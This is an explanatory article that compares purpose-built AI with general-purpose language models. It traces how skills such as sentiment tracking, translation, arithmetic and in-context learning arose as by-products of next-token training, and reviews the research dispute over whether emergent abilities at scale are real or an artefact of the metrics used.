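# Building AI for Specific Purposes and the Unplanned Emergence of General Abilities

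## Two views of how AI gets its abilities

Most modern artificial intelligence (AI) systems acquire their abilities through training, in which a program adjusts a large set of numbers until the system's outputs fit the data its developers supply. Developers differ in how much they decide beforehand about what the system will do. For an email spam filter, they decide nearly everything. They define the task, collect messages that people have labelled as spam or legitimate, train the filter on most of them, and count how often it sorts the rest correctly. Developers of a language model such as OpenAI's GPT-4 train it to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection, then test whether it can translate, summarise or write computer programs.

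A spam filter is a purpose-built system, meaning that its developers choose the data, design and tests for one stated task or field. A language model is a general-purpose model, which learns from broad data and can do many different tasks, including some that nobody listed beforehand. One view is that developers should build AI the way engineers build brakes or bridges, for a stated purpose and with a test of whether it serves that purpose. Another is that broad abilities arise as by-products of training and developers discover them afterwards. These views answer different questions, since the first is mainly about what people should build and the second is about where abilities come from.

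### What developers write and what training fills in

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many small units arranged in layers. Each unit takes in numbers, multiplies each one by a "weight", adds up the products, applies a simple fixed function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. The weights start out random. During training, the network receives an example and produces an output, and a formula called the loss measures how wrong the output is. A procedure called backpropagation then calculates whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would lower the loss, and the program adjusts all the weights accordingly. After many repetitions, the layers learn to pick out useful patterns. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) gives the example of an image network whose first layers detect edges and simple shapes, while deeper layers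 combine these into faces or objects.

For a language model the loss measures how badly the model predicts text. At each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece (a word or part of a word), and over a text of N pieces the loss is

L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(piece t, given all the pieces before it).

A model that always gave the correct next piece a probability of one quarter would have a loss of log 4. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, L. Here it would be 4, as if the model were choosing among four equally likely continuations.

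Developers choose the architecture (how the units connect), the data, the loss and, in later stages, the rewards, but they do not write the procedures the finished network uses to turn an input into an output. Language models learn, for example, that apples grow on trees and that the verb "bring" requires an object, though nobody programs in either fact. Both examples come from an explainer by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes the strategies that the company's models learn as inscrutable to their developers.

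No one writes the internal rules of a neural-network spam filter either. But the filter's loss directly measures how well it sorts mail, which is its job, whereas the language model's loss measures how well it predicts text and has no term for abilities such as translation or chess.

Training a general-purpose model usually takes several stages, and developers steer some much more closely than others. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage, developers gather text from across the internet and remove duplicates and some harmful material. They then spend weeks or months training the model to predict the next word, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. No one has to label anything, because the next word in the text is the correct answer. In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) report the usual rationale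 for why this produces broad skills: to fill gaps in arbitrary sentences, a model has to build an internal representation of the text, which can also be used for other tasks. They leave open whether this representation amounts to "meaning".

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. For instance, a hospital supplier might fine-tune a general model on radiological images. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, and training adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. The score can come from people's preferences between answers or from a verifiable reward, which a program can compute, such as whether a final answer is right or whether code passes its tests. Here developers choose the goal deliberately, but they still do not write the model's method for reaching it.

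According to Bengio and colleagues, developers typically alternate these later stages with tests until the model meets their specifications. A finished chatbot therefore has both targeted skills, for which developers chose data or rewards, and by-product skills, which developed without anyone choosing data or rewards for them. A skill can also come by transfer, when training on one task improves performance on another. For example, rewards for mathematics might improve a model's legal reasoning.

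### The case for a specification

In *Specifications*, Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues (2024) argue that language models lack the kind of specifications found in established engineering, and that this holds the field back. An engineer replacing a car's brakes, for example, can look up what the brakes must do and how to check that they do it. The paper splits a specification into a statement of what the task should accomplish and a way to verify a solution. "Solve x³ − x = 0" provides both, since anyone can check the solutions 0, 1 and −1 by substituting them into the equation, while "Will artificial general intelligence arrive by 2027?" provides neither. In established engineering, specifications let people verify a system, find and repair its faults, divide it into parts, reuse those parts, and let it run without supervision. All of these are harder with a single enormous model that has no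 specification.

Stoica and colleagues use everyday examples. Air Canada had to honour a refund policy that its customer-service chatbot had got wrong, and a Chevrolet dealer's chatbot agreed to sell a late-model car for one dollar. They propose similarly modest remedies: writing down the refund policy and checking answers against it, and setting a minimum price and monitoring the offers.

Much of the case for the engineering view is that task-specific systems are easier to evaluate. Wang and colleagues list three properties of tests for such systems: the target is obvious because the system has one job, evaluators can bound the range of inputs and uses, and different evaluators who use the same data and metrics should get the same result. Evaluators of general-purpose models fall back on broad qualities such as "reasoning", and a reasoning score is often only weakly related to how well a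 model performs in, say, a benefits office.

Another question is who is responsible when a system fails. The developer of a task-specific system often works with the customer and knows the final use, so both can foresee most of the harm it might do. Wang and colleagues point out that in most settings, legal liability is limited to harm that could be foreseen. Courts do not, for example, hold telephone makers liable for crimes that people plan by telephone. A company that sells a model for every use can similarly argue that it could not foresee a particular harm. Wang and colleagues do not think this argument should excuse the company, because the few large developers keep control over core components of what they release.

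The engineering view requires a stated task, a check and a responsible party, and learned systems can meet those requirements. It does not require people to write the internal procedure by hand, which would rule out the neural spam filter as well as the chatbot. Stoica and colleagues treat the reward in reinforcement learning as a weak kind of specification. They note that OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model trained to reason at length, made its most impressive gains in problem-solving, where correct answers are easier to define. They also concede that specification has a drawback, because tolerance of vague requests is one of the main strengths of language models. A user who could specify everything in advance would often have less need of one.

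### Discovered, not designed

The by-product view starts from the difference between what a model is trained to do and what it turns out to be able to do. Programmers specify how a network learns from data, but a new language model's particular abilities are, in the words of CSET's explainer, "discovered, not designed". Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, borrows a similar line from his co-founder Chris Olah, that such systems are grown more than they are built. Developers set the conditions for that growth but do not design the resulting structure.

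Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) state this view most carefully, in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*. "Foundation model" is their term for a model that developers train on broad data and can then adapt to many tasks. They use "emergence" to mean that a system's behaviour is "implicitly induced rather than explicitly constructed", and they trace its growth over about thirty years. With the machine learning of the 1990s, people stopped specifying how to solve a task and let an algorithm infer the method from examples. Experts still had to craft the features, the measurable properties of an image or sentence that the algorithm used. From about 2010, deep learning models learned the features too. With foundation models, even whole functions appeared without anyone building them. Their main example is in-context learning, in which a model performs a new task from a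 description in its prompt, without further training. They write that nobody had specifically trained GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, to do this or anticipated that it would.

The history is persuasive, but it also shows that "emergence" can mean different things. At the first step, people still specified the task and only the method emerged, while by the last step the range of tasks was also open. CSET goes furthest, counting every ability of a neural network as emergent and only the network's simple structure and training algorithm as designed. That is defensible as a description of the network's internal workings, but it doesn't fully explain why a model has one skill and lacks another, because it leaves out the data and rewards, which developers also choose.

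Rogers and Luccioni (2023), in *Position*, make this objection most forcefully. They consider two things it could mean to call a property emergent because the model was "not explicitly trained" for it. The first is that the training data contained nothing that could have taught the property. They know of no evidence that such properties exist, and nobody outside the company could show it when the data is undisclosed. The second is that the developers did not know the relevant data was there. In that case, they remark, training a language model is a very expensive way to find out what is on the Web. They give the example of ChatGPT producing plausible-looking chess moves (many of them illegal), which is not very surprising when the Web is full of game transcripts.

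Their argument refutes the idea that skills come from nowhere. It is weaker against the ordinary by-product view, which requires only that developers did not choose the data to produce the skill. A skill can come directly from the data without anyone having planned it.

### What "emergence" can mean

The oldest relevant sense of "emergence" comes from the study of complex systems. In *More Is Different*, the physicist Philip Anderson (1972) accepted that everything obeys a few fundamental laws but denied that one can reconstruct the world from those laws. He argued that new properties appear at each level of complexity and need their own research. Physicists had all the fundamental laws needed to explain superconductivity, the loss of electrical resistance in some very cold materials, for thirty years before they explained it. Anderson's claim is about levels of description and does not involve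 a designer's intentions.

In writing about AI, "emergent" often has a looser meaning, roughly "not programmed in". Bommasani and colleagues' definition and Olah's comparison with growing things both fit this loose sense. Jason Wei and colleagues introduced a narrow sense in 2022, in which an emergent ability is one that smaller models lack and larger models have. An ability that improves steadily from the smallest model upwards can fit the loose sense but not the narrow one. An ability that developers deliberately worked for can still fit the narrow sense if only their largest model was big enough to learn it.

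Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, complain that researchers use the word "emergence" far too freely, and that "learning" or "compression" would usually do. On their account, emergence requires at least a new and simpler description of a system that still predicts its behaviour without the fine detail. Fluid dynamics provides such a description for water, since engineers can work with pressure and total mass and ignore individual molecules. A sudden jump in a test score is not enough by itself, because a computer program may also fail until someone adds the last loop, and people don't call that emergence.

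Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish "knowledge-out" systems from "knowledge-in" systems. In the knowledge-out systems of physics and chemistry, complex behaviour comes from simple parts following simple rules. Quartz, for example, generates a voltage under pressure, though no one selected or trained it to. Knowledge-in systems, such as brains, economies and language models, extract structure from a complicated environment. People rarely describe engineered systems as emergent, because designers aim at the behaviour they get. If extensive training has in effect programmed a behaviour into a model, Krakauer and colleagues would hardly call that behaviour emergent either.

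Krakauer and colleagues see OthelloGPT as a possible example of genuine emergence. Researchers trained this small network only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello, and found inside it what looked like a representation of the board, which no one had supplied. Krakauer and colleagues are cautious even about this case. Another study described the internal model as a large "bag of heuristics", and the evidence that the network relied on its board to predict moves was weak. But the case illustrates a distinction that the loose sense of emergence misses, between what the researchers trained the network to do (predict legal moves) and what may have arisen as a by-product (a representation of the board).

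### Three questions for any case

Because "emergent" covers so much, it is more informative to ask, about a given skill, whether the developers wanted broad abilities, whether they chose data or rewards for that particular skill, and whether anyone predicted it.

Amodei, who worked on GPT-3 at OpenAI, told the Council on Foreign Relations that around 2019 and 2020 he and his colleagues came to believe that more computation and data would improve AI systems at cognitive tasks of all kinds. They wanted and expected broad abilities, but particular skills still surprised them. Matuschak, in *Emergent capabilities of large foundation models often surprise their creators*, quotes a press report of a talk in which Amodei recalled that the company learned from a user's tweet that GPT-3 could make websites in JavaScript. So for GPT-3 the answer to the first question is yes and the answer to the third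 is no, and by Amodei's account the skill does not seem to have been a target.

Chess was a targeted skill in GPT-4, a model whose makers wanted breadth, though to an outsider it would look like something the model had picked up from the Web. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), a paper on training strong models with weaker supervisors, reports that the chess games in GPT-4's pretraining data came only from players with an Elo rating of at least 1800, about the level of a strong club player. Somebody therefore chose the games for quality of play, but that doesn't show whether anyone predicted how well the model would play.

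The answer to the third question depends on what people are trying to forecast. CSET explains that loss falls smoothly and predictably as models grow, while scores on individual tasks change less evenly. The Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran forecasting competitions on such scores. The forecasts made in 2021 for 2022 were far too low, but those made in 2022 for 2023 were much more accurate. Rogers and Luccioni add that when OpenAI successfully predicted a GPT-4 test result from much smaller models, it knew beforehand which test it would use. Nobody can make this kind of prediction about a skill they haven't thought to test.

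None of the three answers settles what anyone ought to build. A person can believe that abilities emerge, in the loose sense, and for that reason think AI should be purpose-built. Bommasani and colleagues supply most of the premises for this argument, though they do not draw that conclusion. Foundation models owe their power to qualities no one explicitly constructed, which makes them hard to understand and liable to fail in unexpected ways, and every system adapted from such a model may inherit its flaws. Developers who cannot list everything a model will be able to do cannot test all of it before release, and for some uses that may be reason enough to prefer a system with one job. Someone else can accept all of this and keep the general model, with checks on each application; Wang and colleagues favour rules aimed mostly at uses and consequences. The choice depends partly on whether developers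 can keep a model narrow without losing the skill they wanted from it, which is a factual question the by-product view does not settle.

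## GPT-2 and GPT-3: skills learned by predicting text

### A unit that tracked sentiment

Before OpenAI built its GPT models, three of its researchers trained a much smaller network on more than 82 million Amazon product reviews, about 38 billion bytes of text (in English a byte is usually one character). *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017) describes how the network read each review one byte at a time and learned to predict the next byte. It had a single multiplicative LSTM layer of 4,096 units. Each unit holds a number and updates it after every byte, so together the units keep a running summary of the review. Training took about a month on four graphics processors and used no labels showing which reviews were favourable.

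The researchers then froze the network and fitted a simple classifier to the values of its 4,096 units, using reviews already labeled positive or negative. Among the units the classifier relied on, they found one that tracked a review's sentiment almost by itself. A single cut-off on that unit's value sorted reviews from the film site IMDB into positive and negative with 92.3% accuracy. Using all 4,096 units raised this only to 92.9%, while the best system of the time reached 94.1%. When the researchers held the unit at a positive or negative value during text generation, the network wrote reviews in the matching tone, though the negative ones sometimes included a kind word.

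Radford and colleagues were looking for sentiment, and they chose Amazon reviews because they wanted a network that represented it well. They had not planned for it to appear in a single readable unit, and they left open why it did. One possibility they raised is that sentiment is very useful for predicting a review, since someone who has complained for three sentences will probably go on complaining. The network did poorly at judging how closely two image captions matched in meaning, which they attributed to training it only on product reviews. They proposed training on a wider mix of text.

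### GPT-2 and ten megabytes of French

Two years later OpenAI did so with GPT-2. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, collected web pages from Reddit links that had at least three "karma", a rough count of other users' approval. The collection had about 8 million documents and 40 gigabytes of text. They trained four models, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). All four were transformers, which can draw directly on any earlier part of the text when predicting the next piece.

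The researchers tested the models on tasks such as translation and summarising without any further training. To get a summary, they put "TL;DR:" after a news article, because people online write this abbreviation ("too long; didn't read") before a summary. GPT-2's summaries barely beat three sentences picked at random from the article. But their score fell by 6.4 points when the researchers left out the cue, so the cue did affect the model's output.

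To test translation, the researchers gave GPT-2 pairs of English and French sentences, followed by a new sentence to translate. They scored the results with BLEU, which rates from 0 to 100 how closely a translation's wording matches a human translator's. GPT-2 scored 5 from English into French, slightly worse than replacing each word using an automatically built dictionary. It scored 11.5 from French into English, while the best system that had learned without paired translations scored 33.5.

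These translations are bad, but Radford and colleagues were surprised to get any, because they had deliberately removed non-English pages from the data. They searched what was left and found about 10 megabytes of French, about 1/500 of what researchers normally used for this kind of system. Some of it appeared next to an English translation, as in an English page that quoted a man who hated the word "perfume" and preferred the French "parfum".

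### GPT-3 and examples in the prompt

GPT-3 used much the same method as GPT-2, with over a hundred times as many parameters. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained eight models, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens (pieces of text) each, and called the largest GPT-3.

Much of the GPT-3 paper is about few-shot prompting. To get the French for "cheese", a user can type "apple = pomme", "bread = pain" and then "cheese =", and let the model continue. After "cheese =" alone, many continuations are plausible, including a price or a definition. The two earlier lines make a French noun far more likely, so the model's best prediction is "fromage". The model's weights don't change, so it keeps nothing from the examples once the prompt is gone. Brown and colleagues call a prompt zero-shot if it has only an instruction,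 one-shot if it adds one example, and few-shot if it has as many examples as fit in the model's context window, typically 10 to 100. By this definition GPT-2's translation test was few-shot, although its makers called it zero-shot.

The table gives scores by model size for translation from Romanian into English and for adding two numbers below 100.

| Parameters | Romanian to English, zero-shot (BLEU) | Romanian to English, few-shot (BLEU) | Two-digit addition, zero-shot (% correct) | Two-digit addition, few-shot (% correct) |
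|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.1 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| 350 million | 2.7 | 20.7 | 0.7 | 4.1 |
| 760 million | 3.1 | 25.8 | 0.7 | 3.5 |
| 1.3 billion | 3.2 | 29.2 | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| 2.7 billion | 16.3 | 33.1 | 1.1 | 8.9 |
| 6.7 billion | 8.3 | 34.8 | 2.5 | 11.9 |
| 13 billion | 20.2 | 37.0 | 15.4 | 55.5 |
| 175 billion | 19.9 | 39.5 | 76.9 | 100 |

Brown and colleagues describe translation as improving smoothly with size in every setting. That fits the few-shot results much better than the zero-shot ones, where the score halves between 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters. Few-shot accuracy on addition stays below 12% for six models and then rises sharply, a pattern whose meaning researchers later disputed. GPT-3 got 80% of three-digit additions right, but only about a quarter of four-digit ones and about a tenth of five-digit ones. General-purpose models have since progressed to Olympiad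 mathematics with the help of reinforcement learning.

To check whether GPT-3 had memorized the sums from the Web, Brown and colleagues searched its training data for their 2,000 three-digit addition problems, written with either a plus sign or the word "plus", and found 17. The model's mistakes also looked like errors in calculation, such as failing to carry a 1. The search would have missed sums in other layouts, and it offers little evidence about two-digit addition, which has only 10,000 possible problems. Still, it makes memorization an unlikely explanation for the model's 80% accuracy on three-digit sums.

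Brown and colleagues leave open whether examples in a prompt teach the model a task or only show it which task to do. In Romanian translation, a single example raised GPT-3's score from 19.9 to 38.6 BLEU. Nobody can learn Romanian from one sentence pair, so the example must mostly have shown the model what to do with knowledge it already had. An artificial puzzle gives better evidence that the model learns from the examples. The researchers put a random symbol between the letters of a word and asked for the original. GPT-3 solved 8% of these puzzles from an instruction alone, 45% after one example and 67% after a hundred.

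### Why predicting text can produce skills

A model in training might have to predict what follows "The lamp cost £17 and the shade cost £25, so together they cost £". A model that has learned only that a two-digit number comes next might spread its probability evenly over the 90 numbers from 10 to 99, for a loss of log 90, or about 4.5. A model that can add might give "42" a probability of 0.9, for a loss of about 0.1. Training on text like this therefore favours weights that do addition. Likewise, training on sentences that begin "The capital of Australia is" favours weights that store a fact.

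In the GPT-2 paper, Radford and colleagues generalise this argument. A system built for one task learns to estimate p(output | input), the probability of each possible output for a given input. A general system must also take the task into account, so it needs p(output | input, task). For example, a web page might announce a French translation, quote the English and then give the French. A language model that predicts the French from everything before it is estimating this probability, with the announcement as the task and the English as the input. The loss a translation system would minimise is therefore already part of the language model's total loss, and a model that predicted all text as well as possible would also translate as well as possible.

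Real training stops far short of that ideal. Radford and colleagues report that in preliminary experiments, models learned tasks much more slowly by predicting text than from direct supervision. Sums are also a tiny share of all text, so learning to add barely changes the average loss. This may be partly why the smaller GPT-3 models never learned to add, though Brown and colleagues did not test that explanation.

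### Induction heads

The argument about loss explains why a skill would help with prediction, but not what a network computes when it uses the skill. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic found at least part of the mechanism for learning from the prompt. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), they studied 34 transformers at many points during training, focusing on attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in the text. At each position, a head gives every earlier position a weight and copies information mainly from those with the highest weights.

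An induction head is an attention head that works with another head in an earlier layer to continue a pattern that has already occurred in the text. For example, if the name "Dursleys" appears early in a story as the tokens "D", "urs" and "leys", and the model later reads "D" and "urs" again, the induction head helps it predict "leys".

1. The head in the earlier layer has already marked every position with the token just before it. The position of the old "leys" therefore carries the information "comes after urs".
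2. The induction head compares the current token, "urs", with these marks and finds a match at the old "leys".
3. It copies "leys" from there, which raises the probability that the model will predict "leys" next.

In symbols, the rule is [A][B] … [A] → [B], and it works for any A and B, including random tokens that never occur together in the training data. Nobody wrote this small, general procedure. Learning it also made the models worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter" in *Harry Potter*, because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

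Translating "cheese" takes more than copying a name. Olsson and colleagues think that larger models use a looser version of the rule, in which the earlier A and B only have to resemble the current ones. In a model with 13 billion parameters, they found a head that copied repeated random tokens, as induction heads do, and also helped with translation. Given the same sentence in English, French and German, it attended to the word in the earlier versions that matched the next word in meaning, even where the word order differed. In a made-up task that labelled a month with a fruit "1" and a colour with an animal "2", another head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right category.

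There is strong evidence that these heads drive in-context learning in small models. Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token than the 50th. This advantage rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 (in units of loss) during a short period early in training, when induction heads also formed. One-layer models can't form induction heads, and their advantage stayed small. When the researchers changed the design so that one layer was enough, one-layer models improved too. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning.

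They could not run the removal test on their largest models, where the evidence is mostly that induction heads and in-context learning appear together. Other mechanisms might form at the same time and account for much of the learning. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) extends the causal evidence somewhat by switching off every induction head in three models that were predicting artificial token sequences. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters then did no better than chance. The model with 3 billion did much worse but stayed above chance, and switching off the same number of other heads made little difference. All three models are far smaller than GPT-3, and artificial sequences are simpler than most prompts.

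Developers influence when induction heads appear, even though they don't design them. Training on longer stretches of text delays their appearance, according to *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025). The paper also cites earlier experiments in which in-context learning depended on "burstiness", the tendency of words in natural language to occur in clusters.

### How unplanned were these skills?

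OpenAI was trying to build general systems well before GPT-2. Its charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and commits the company to trying to build it directly. The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* covered the charter as new in April 2018, the year before GPT-2. Brockman and Sutskever repeated the aim in *The OpenAI Mission* when explaining why the company needed to raise more money. Sutskever also co-wrote the sentiment, GPT-2 and GPT-3 papers.

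The GPT-2 paper applies this aim to language. Its title describes models that learn many tasks without labelled examples, and Radford and colleagues open by complaining that existing systems are "narrow experts" rather than the "competent generalists" they would like. They say they wanted varied text because it would contain demonstrations of many tasks. Other researchers had improved their score on one test by training on web pages that resembled it. Radford and colleagues chose not to do this because they didn't want to assume in advance which tasks the model would perform.

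In-context learning in GPT-3 was less of a surprise than people sometimes suggest. GPT-2's makers had already put example translations in a prompt, though Bommasani and colleagues wrote that nobody had anticipated the ability. Brown and colleagues thought it plausible that the ability would improve strongly with size, and say they trained GPT-3 to test this. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that participants in a discussion of GPT-3 still found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from a larger model and more data.

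Translation is a good test of how much of a model's skill its training data explains. In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (2023), Briakou and colleagues searched the training text of PaLM, a large Google model, and found many pairs of translated sentences. They then trained smaller models with and without such text. Removing it made translation substantially worse, although the effect shrank as the models grew, which suggests that larger models can learn more of the skill from unpaired text. These results support Rogers and Luccioni's suspicion that the examples are somewhere in the data. They also support the by-product view, because nobody had included the pairs in order to teach translation.

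The training objective also affects how well a model performs a skill. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy and colleagues argue that people can understand a language model's strengths and weaknesses by considering the task it was trained to do, which was to predict the next word of mostly internet text. One example is rot-13, a cipher that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet. A language model decodes a message better when the result is a likely piece of English, even though likelihood should be irrelevant to the task and an ordinary decoding program works equally well on any message. Given the training objective, McCoy and colleagues find it remarkable that a language model can decode rot-13 at all.

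GPT-3's results show the effect of another design choice, how text is split into tokens. The model scored under 1% at reversing the letters of a word, even when given a hundred examples. Its tokens average about 0.7 of a word, so it does not receive most words letter by letter. Brown and colleagues suspect a similar cause for its weak translation into Romanian (21 BLEU, against 39.5 in the other direction), because GPT-3 used the tokenizer OpenAI had developed for GPT-2's almost entirely English data.

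### Answers to the three questions

OpenAI wanted GPT-2 and GPT-3 to have broad abilities and said so in advance. The 2017 researchers had a narrower goal, a good representation of sentiment, and used simple next-character prediction to get it.

These skills differ in whether the training data was chosen for them. Sentiment was a targeted skill, since the researchers picked the reviews for it. Translation in GPT-2 was a clear by-product, because the model's makers had tried to remove non-English text. Translation in GPT-3 was partly targeted. Brown and colleagues deliberately included more text in other languages, about 7% of the words, but they did not collect translations or change the training objective for the task. They describe GPT-3's arithmetic as coming without task-specific training, which makes it a by-product too.

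OpenAI's researchers speculated that a large enough language model would begin to perform tasks it had seen demonstrated. GPT-2 did, though its ability to translate French surprised them. For GPT-3, they correctly expected that larger models would learn better from prompts, but their hypothesis included no numerical prediction for addition or any other particular skill.

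## The BIG-Bench results and the dispute over emergent abilities

When OpenAI tested eight sizes of GPT-3 on few-shot addition, accuracy was low in the six smallest models and rose steeply in the two largest. Two years later, researchers mostly at Google collected dozens of results with a similar pattern and argued that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from smaller models. The dispute that followed is about whether researchers can forecast such jumps.

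### Abilities that smaller models lack

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* by Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) gives the narrow definition of an emergent ability, as one that smaller models lack and larger models have. The researchers measure a model's scale mainly by the number of floating-point operations (FLOPs), or single arithmetic steps, used to train it. On their graphs, the score for an emergent ability stays close to chance over a wide range of scales and then climbs well above it.

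Several of their examples come from BIG-Bench, a collection of tests for language models. According to *Beyond the Imitation Game*, the paper that introduced it, 450 authors at 132 institutions contributed 204 tasks on subjects from linguistics and childhood development to physics and social bias. They wanted to find out what language models could do and might soon be able to do, because larger models kept showing new abilities that researchers understood poorly.

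One BIG-Bench task tests three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 models' scores stay close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training computation, then rise sharply with the 13-billion-parameter model, at 2 × 10²² FLOPs. Scores for Google's LaMDA models show the same pattern but rise at 10²³ FLOPs and 68 billion parameters. Scores for unscrambling words and for answering questions in Persian jump at roughly the same scale.

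MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, gives a similar curve. Each question has four options, so guessing earns about 25%. In three model families, models trained with about 10²² FLOPs or fewer did no better than guessing on average, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ FLOPs did much better.

Another test, Word in Context, shows that failures can mislead forecasters too. In this test, a model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one example, and Brown and colleagues suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters and about eight times the training computation of GPT-3, later beat chance without the changes they had proposed.

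Wei and colleagues say these thresholds could change. Better data, for instance, might let a smaller model learn the same ability. They claim that someone who had only the smaller models' scores would have had no reason to expect the rise.

### How a metric can produce a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that the jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. In its slides, Stanford's ReFORM Reading Group (2026) explains the objection in terms of the probability that a model gets each token right, which can rise smoothly while the score researchers compute from it does not.

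If a model gets each digit of a sum's five-digit answer right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵.

| Probability that each digit is right | Average number of digits right, out of 5 | Probability that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.0003 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.03 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 0.33 |
| 0.95 | 4.75 | 0.77 |

Between the first two rows, the model's accuracy per digit rises a great deal, but its score for exact answers stays close to zero. Between the last two, accuracy rises half as much, but the score gains more than 40 percentage points. The slope of p⁵ is 5p⁴, so one more percentage point of accuracy per digit adds about 0.3 points to the score when p is 0.5 and about 4 points when p is 0.95. The effect is stronger for longer answers. With ten digits, p values of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95 give scores of 0.001, 0.11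 and 0.60.

A short test hides early progress even more. At p = 0.3 the model gets a five-digit answer right about once in 400 attempts. On a test of 100 questions it would most likely get none right, and its score on the graph would be the same as that of a model that cannot add at all.

Schaeffer and his co-authors therefore rescored arithmetic with measures that give credit for partly correct answers. Quanta Magazine reports that larger models got progressively more digits right, with no sudden jump. In *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage*, Schaeffer told Stanford HAI that the mirage exists only because of the choice of metric.

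The calculation assumes that every digit is equally hard and that errors are independent, but carrying a 1 makes one digit depend on another. It also doesn't flatten every curve. GPT-3's accuracy on two-digit sums rose from 11.9% to 55.5% between the models with 6.7 and 13 billion parameters. If every answer had two digits, accuracy per digit would have risen from about 34% to about 74%, which is still a large increase for a model about twice the size.

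Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection, warning that scoring only exact matches as correct can make many small improvements look like one big one. For six BIG-Bench tasks, they also measured the loss on the correct answer, and found that it improved even among small models whose scores were flat. They still thought this explanation was incomplete, because jumps also occur in classification tasks, where the model only has to choose an option rather than produce a long string exactly. The falling loss also did not show at what scale the score would begin to rise.

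### Jumps that remain

One reply is that people often need the exact answer. A payment sent to an account number with one wrong digit does not reach the right person, so the jump from 3% to 77% matters to users. This is a reason to think the jump is important, but not that it was unpredictable, since anyone who had tracked p could have predicted it.

A jump that remains under a smoother measure would be a stronger reply. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, looked for one by training more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They tested the three main models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, about every 43 billion tokens during training, and plotted the scores against pretraining loss instead of model size.

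On each of twelve tests, the points from all three models fell along the same curve. A small model that had trained for longer performed like a larger one with the same loss, which suggests that size is the wrong measure for Wei's definition. Du and colleagues point out that Meta's LLaMA, with 13 billion parameters, outperforms the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU despite using less computation. They propose calling an ability emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it.

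Scores on eight of the tests improved from the start as loss fell. The other four tests were MMLU, the Chinese exam C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. On these, every model scored at chance until its loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. Du and colleagues suspect that the difference arises because these four tests are harder, since MMLU has a similar format to one of the tests on which scores improved smoothly.

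They then replaced accuracy on the two exams with the probability the model assigned to the correct option, a continuous measure, and the threshold was still there. They also tried the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth (1 for the correct option, 0 for the rest), so lower is better. This score improved before the threshold, but it can improve without the model learning anything about the subject. With four options, a model that guesses by putting 100% on a random option averages 1.5, while one that guesses by putting 25% on each scores 0.75.

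Compounding errors don't easily explain the exam results. The evidence from the maths problems is weaker, because Du and colleagues report the check on continuous measures only for the exams, and a model can make an error at any of the several steps in a word problem. The value 2.2 is specific to one collection of text, one tokenizer and one architecture. Another developer couldn't use it to predict when its own model would start passing exams, and Du and colleagues found it only after they had trained models above and below it.

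### The same model with a different random start

Each point on Wei's graphs is a single model, whose performance depends partly on the random weights it started with. Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared models of the same size that started with different random weights, and found that on many tasks a model either solves the task reliably or fails entirely. The share of models that succeed grows with model size.

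This can also make gradual progress look like a threshold. Suppose that 20% of starts succeed at one size and 80% at the next. A researcher who trains one model of each size has a 64% chance of seeing the smaller one fail and the larger one succeed. The graph would make the smaller size look incapable of the task, even though one start in five would have learned it.

The summary of Zhao's results comes from *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which studied when skills appear during training. It used Pythia, a family of open models with copies saved throughout training, in five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random starts for each size. In one task, the prompt counts from 1 to 9, starts again at 1 and stops at 8, and the model has to continue with 9. All ten models learned this at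 both 160 million and 410 million parameters, but some of the smaller models never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, though the timing varied considerably among models of the same size.

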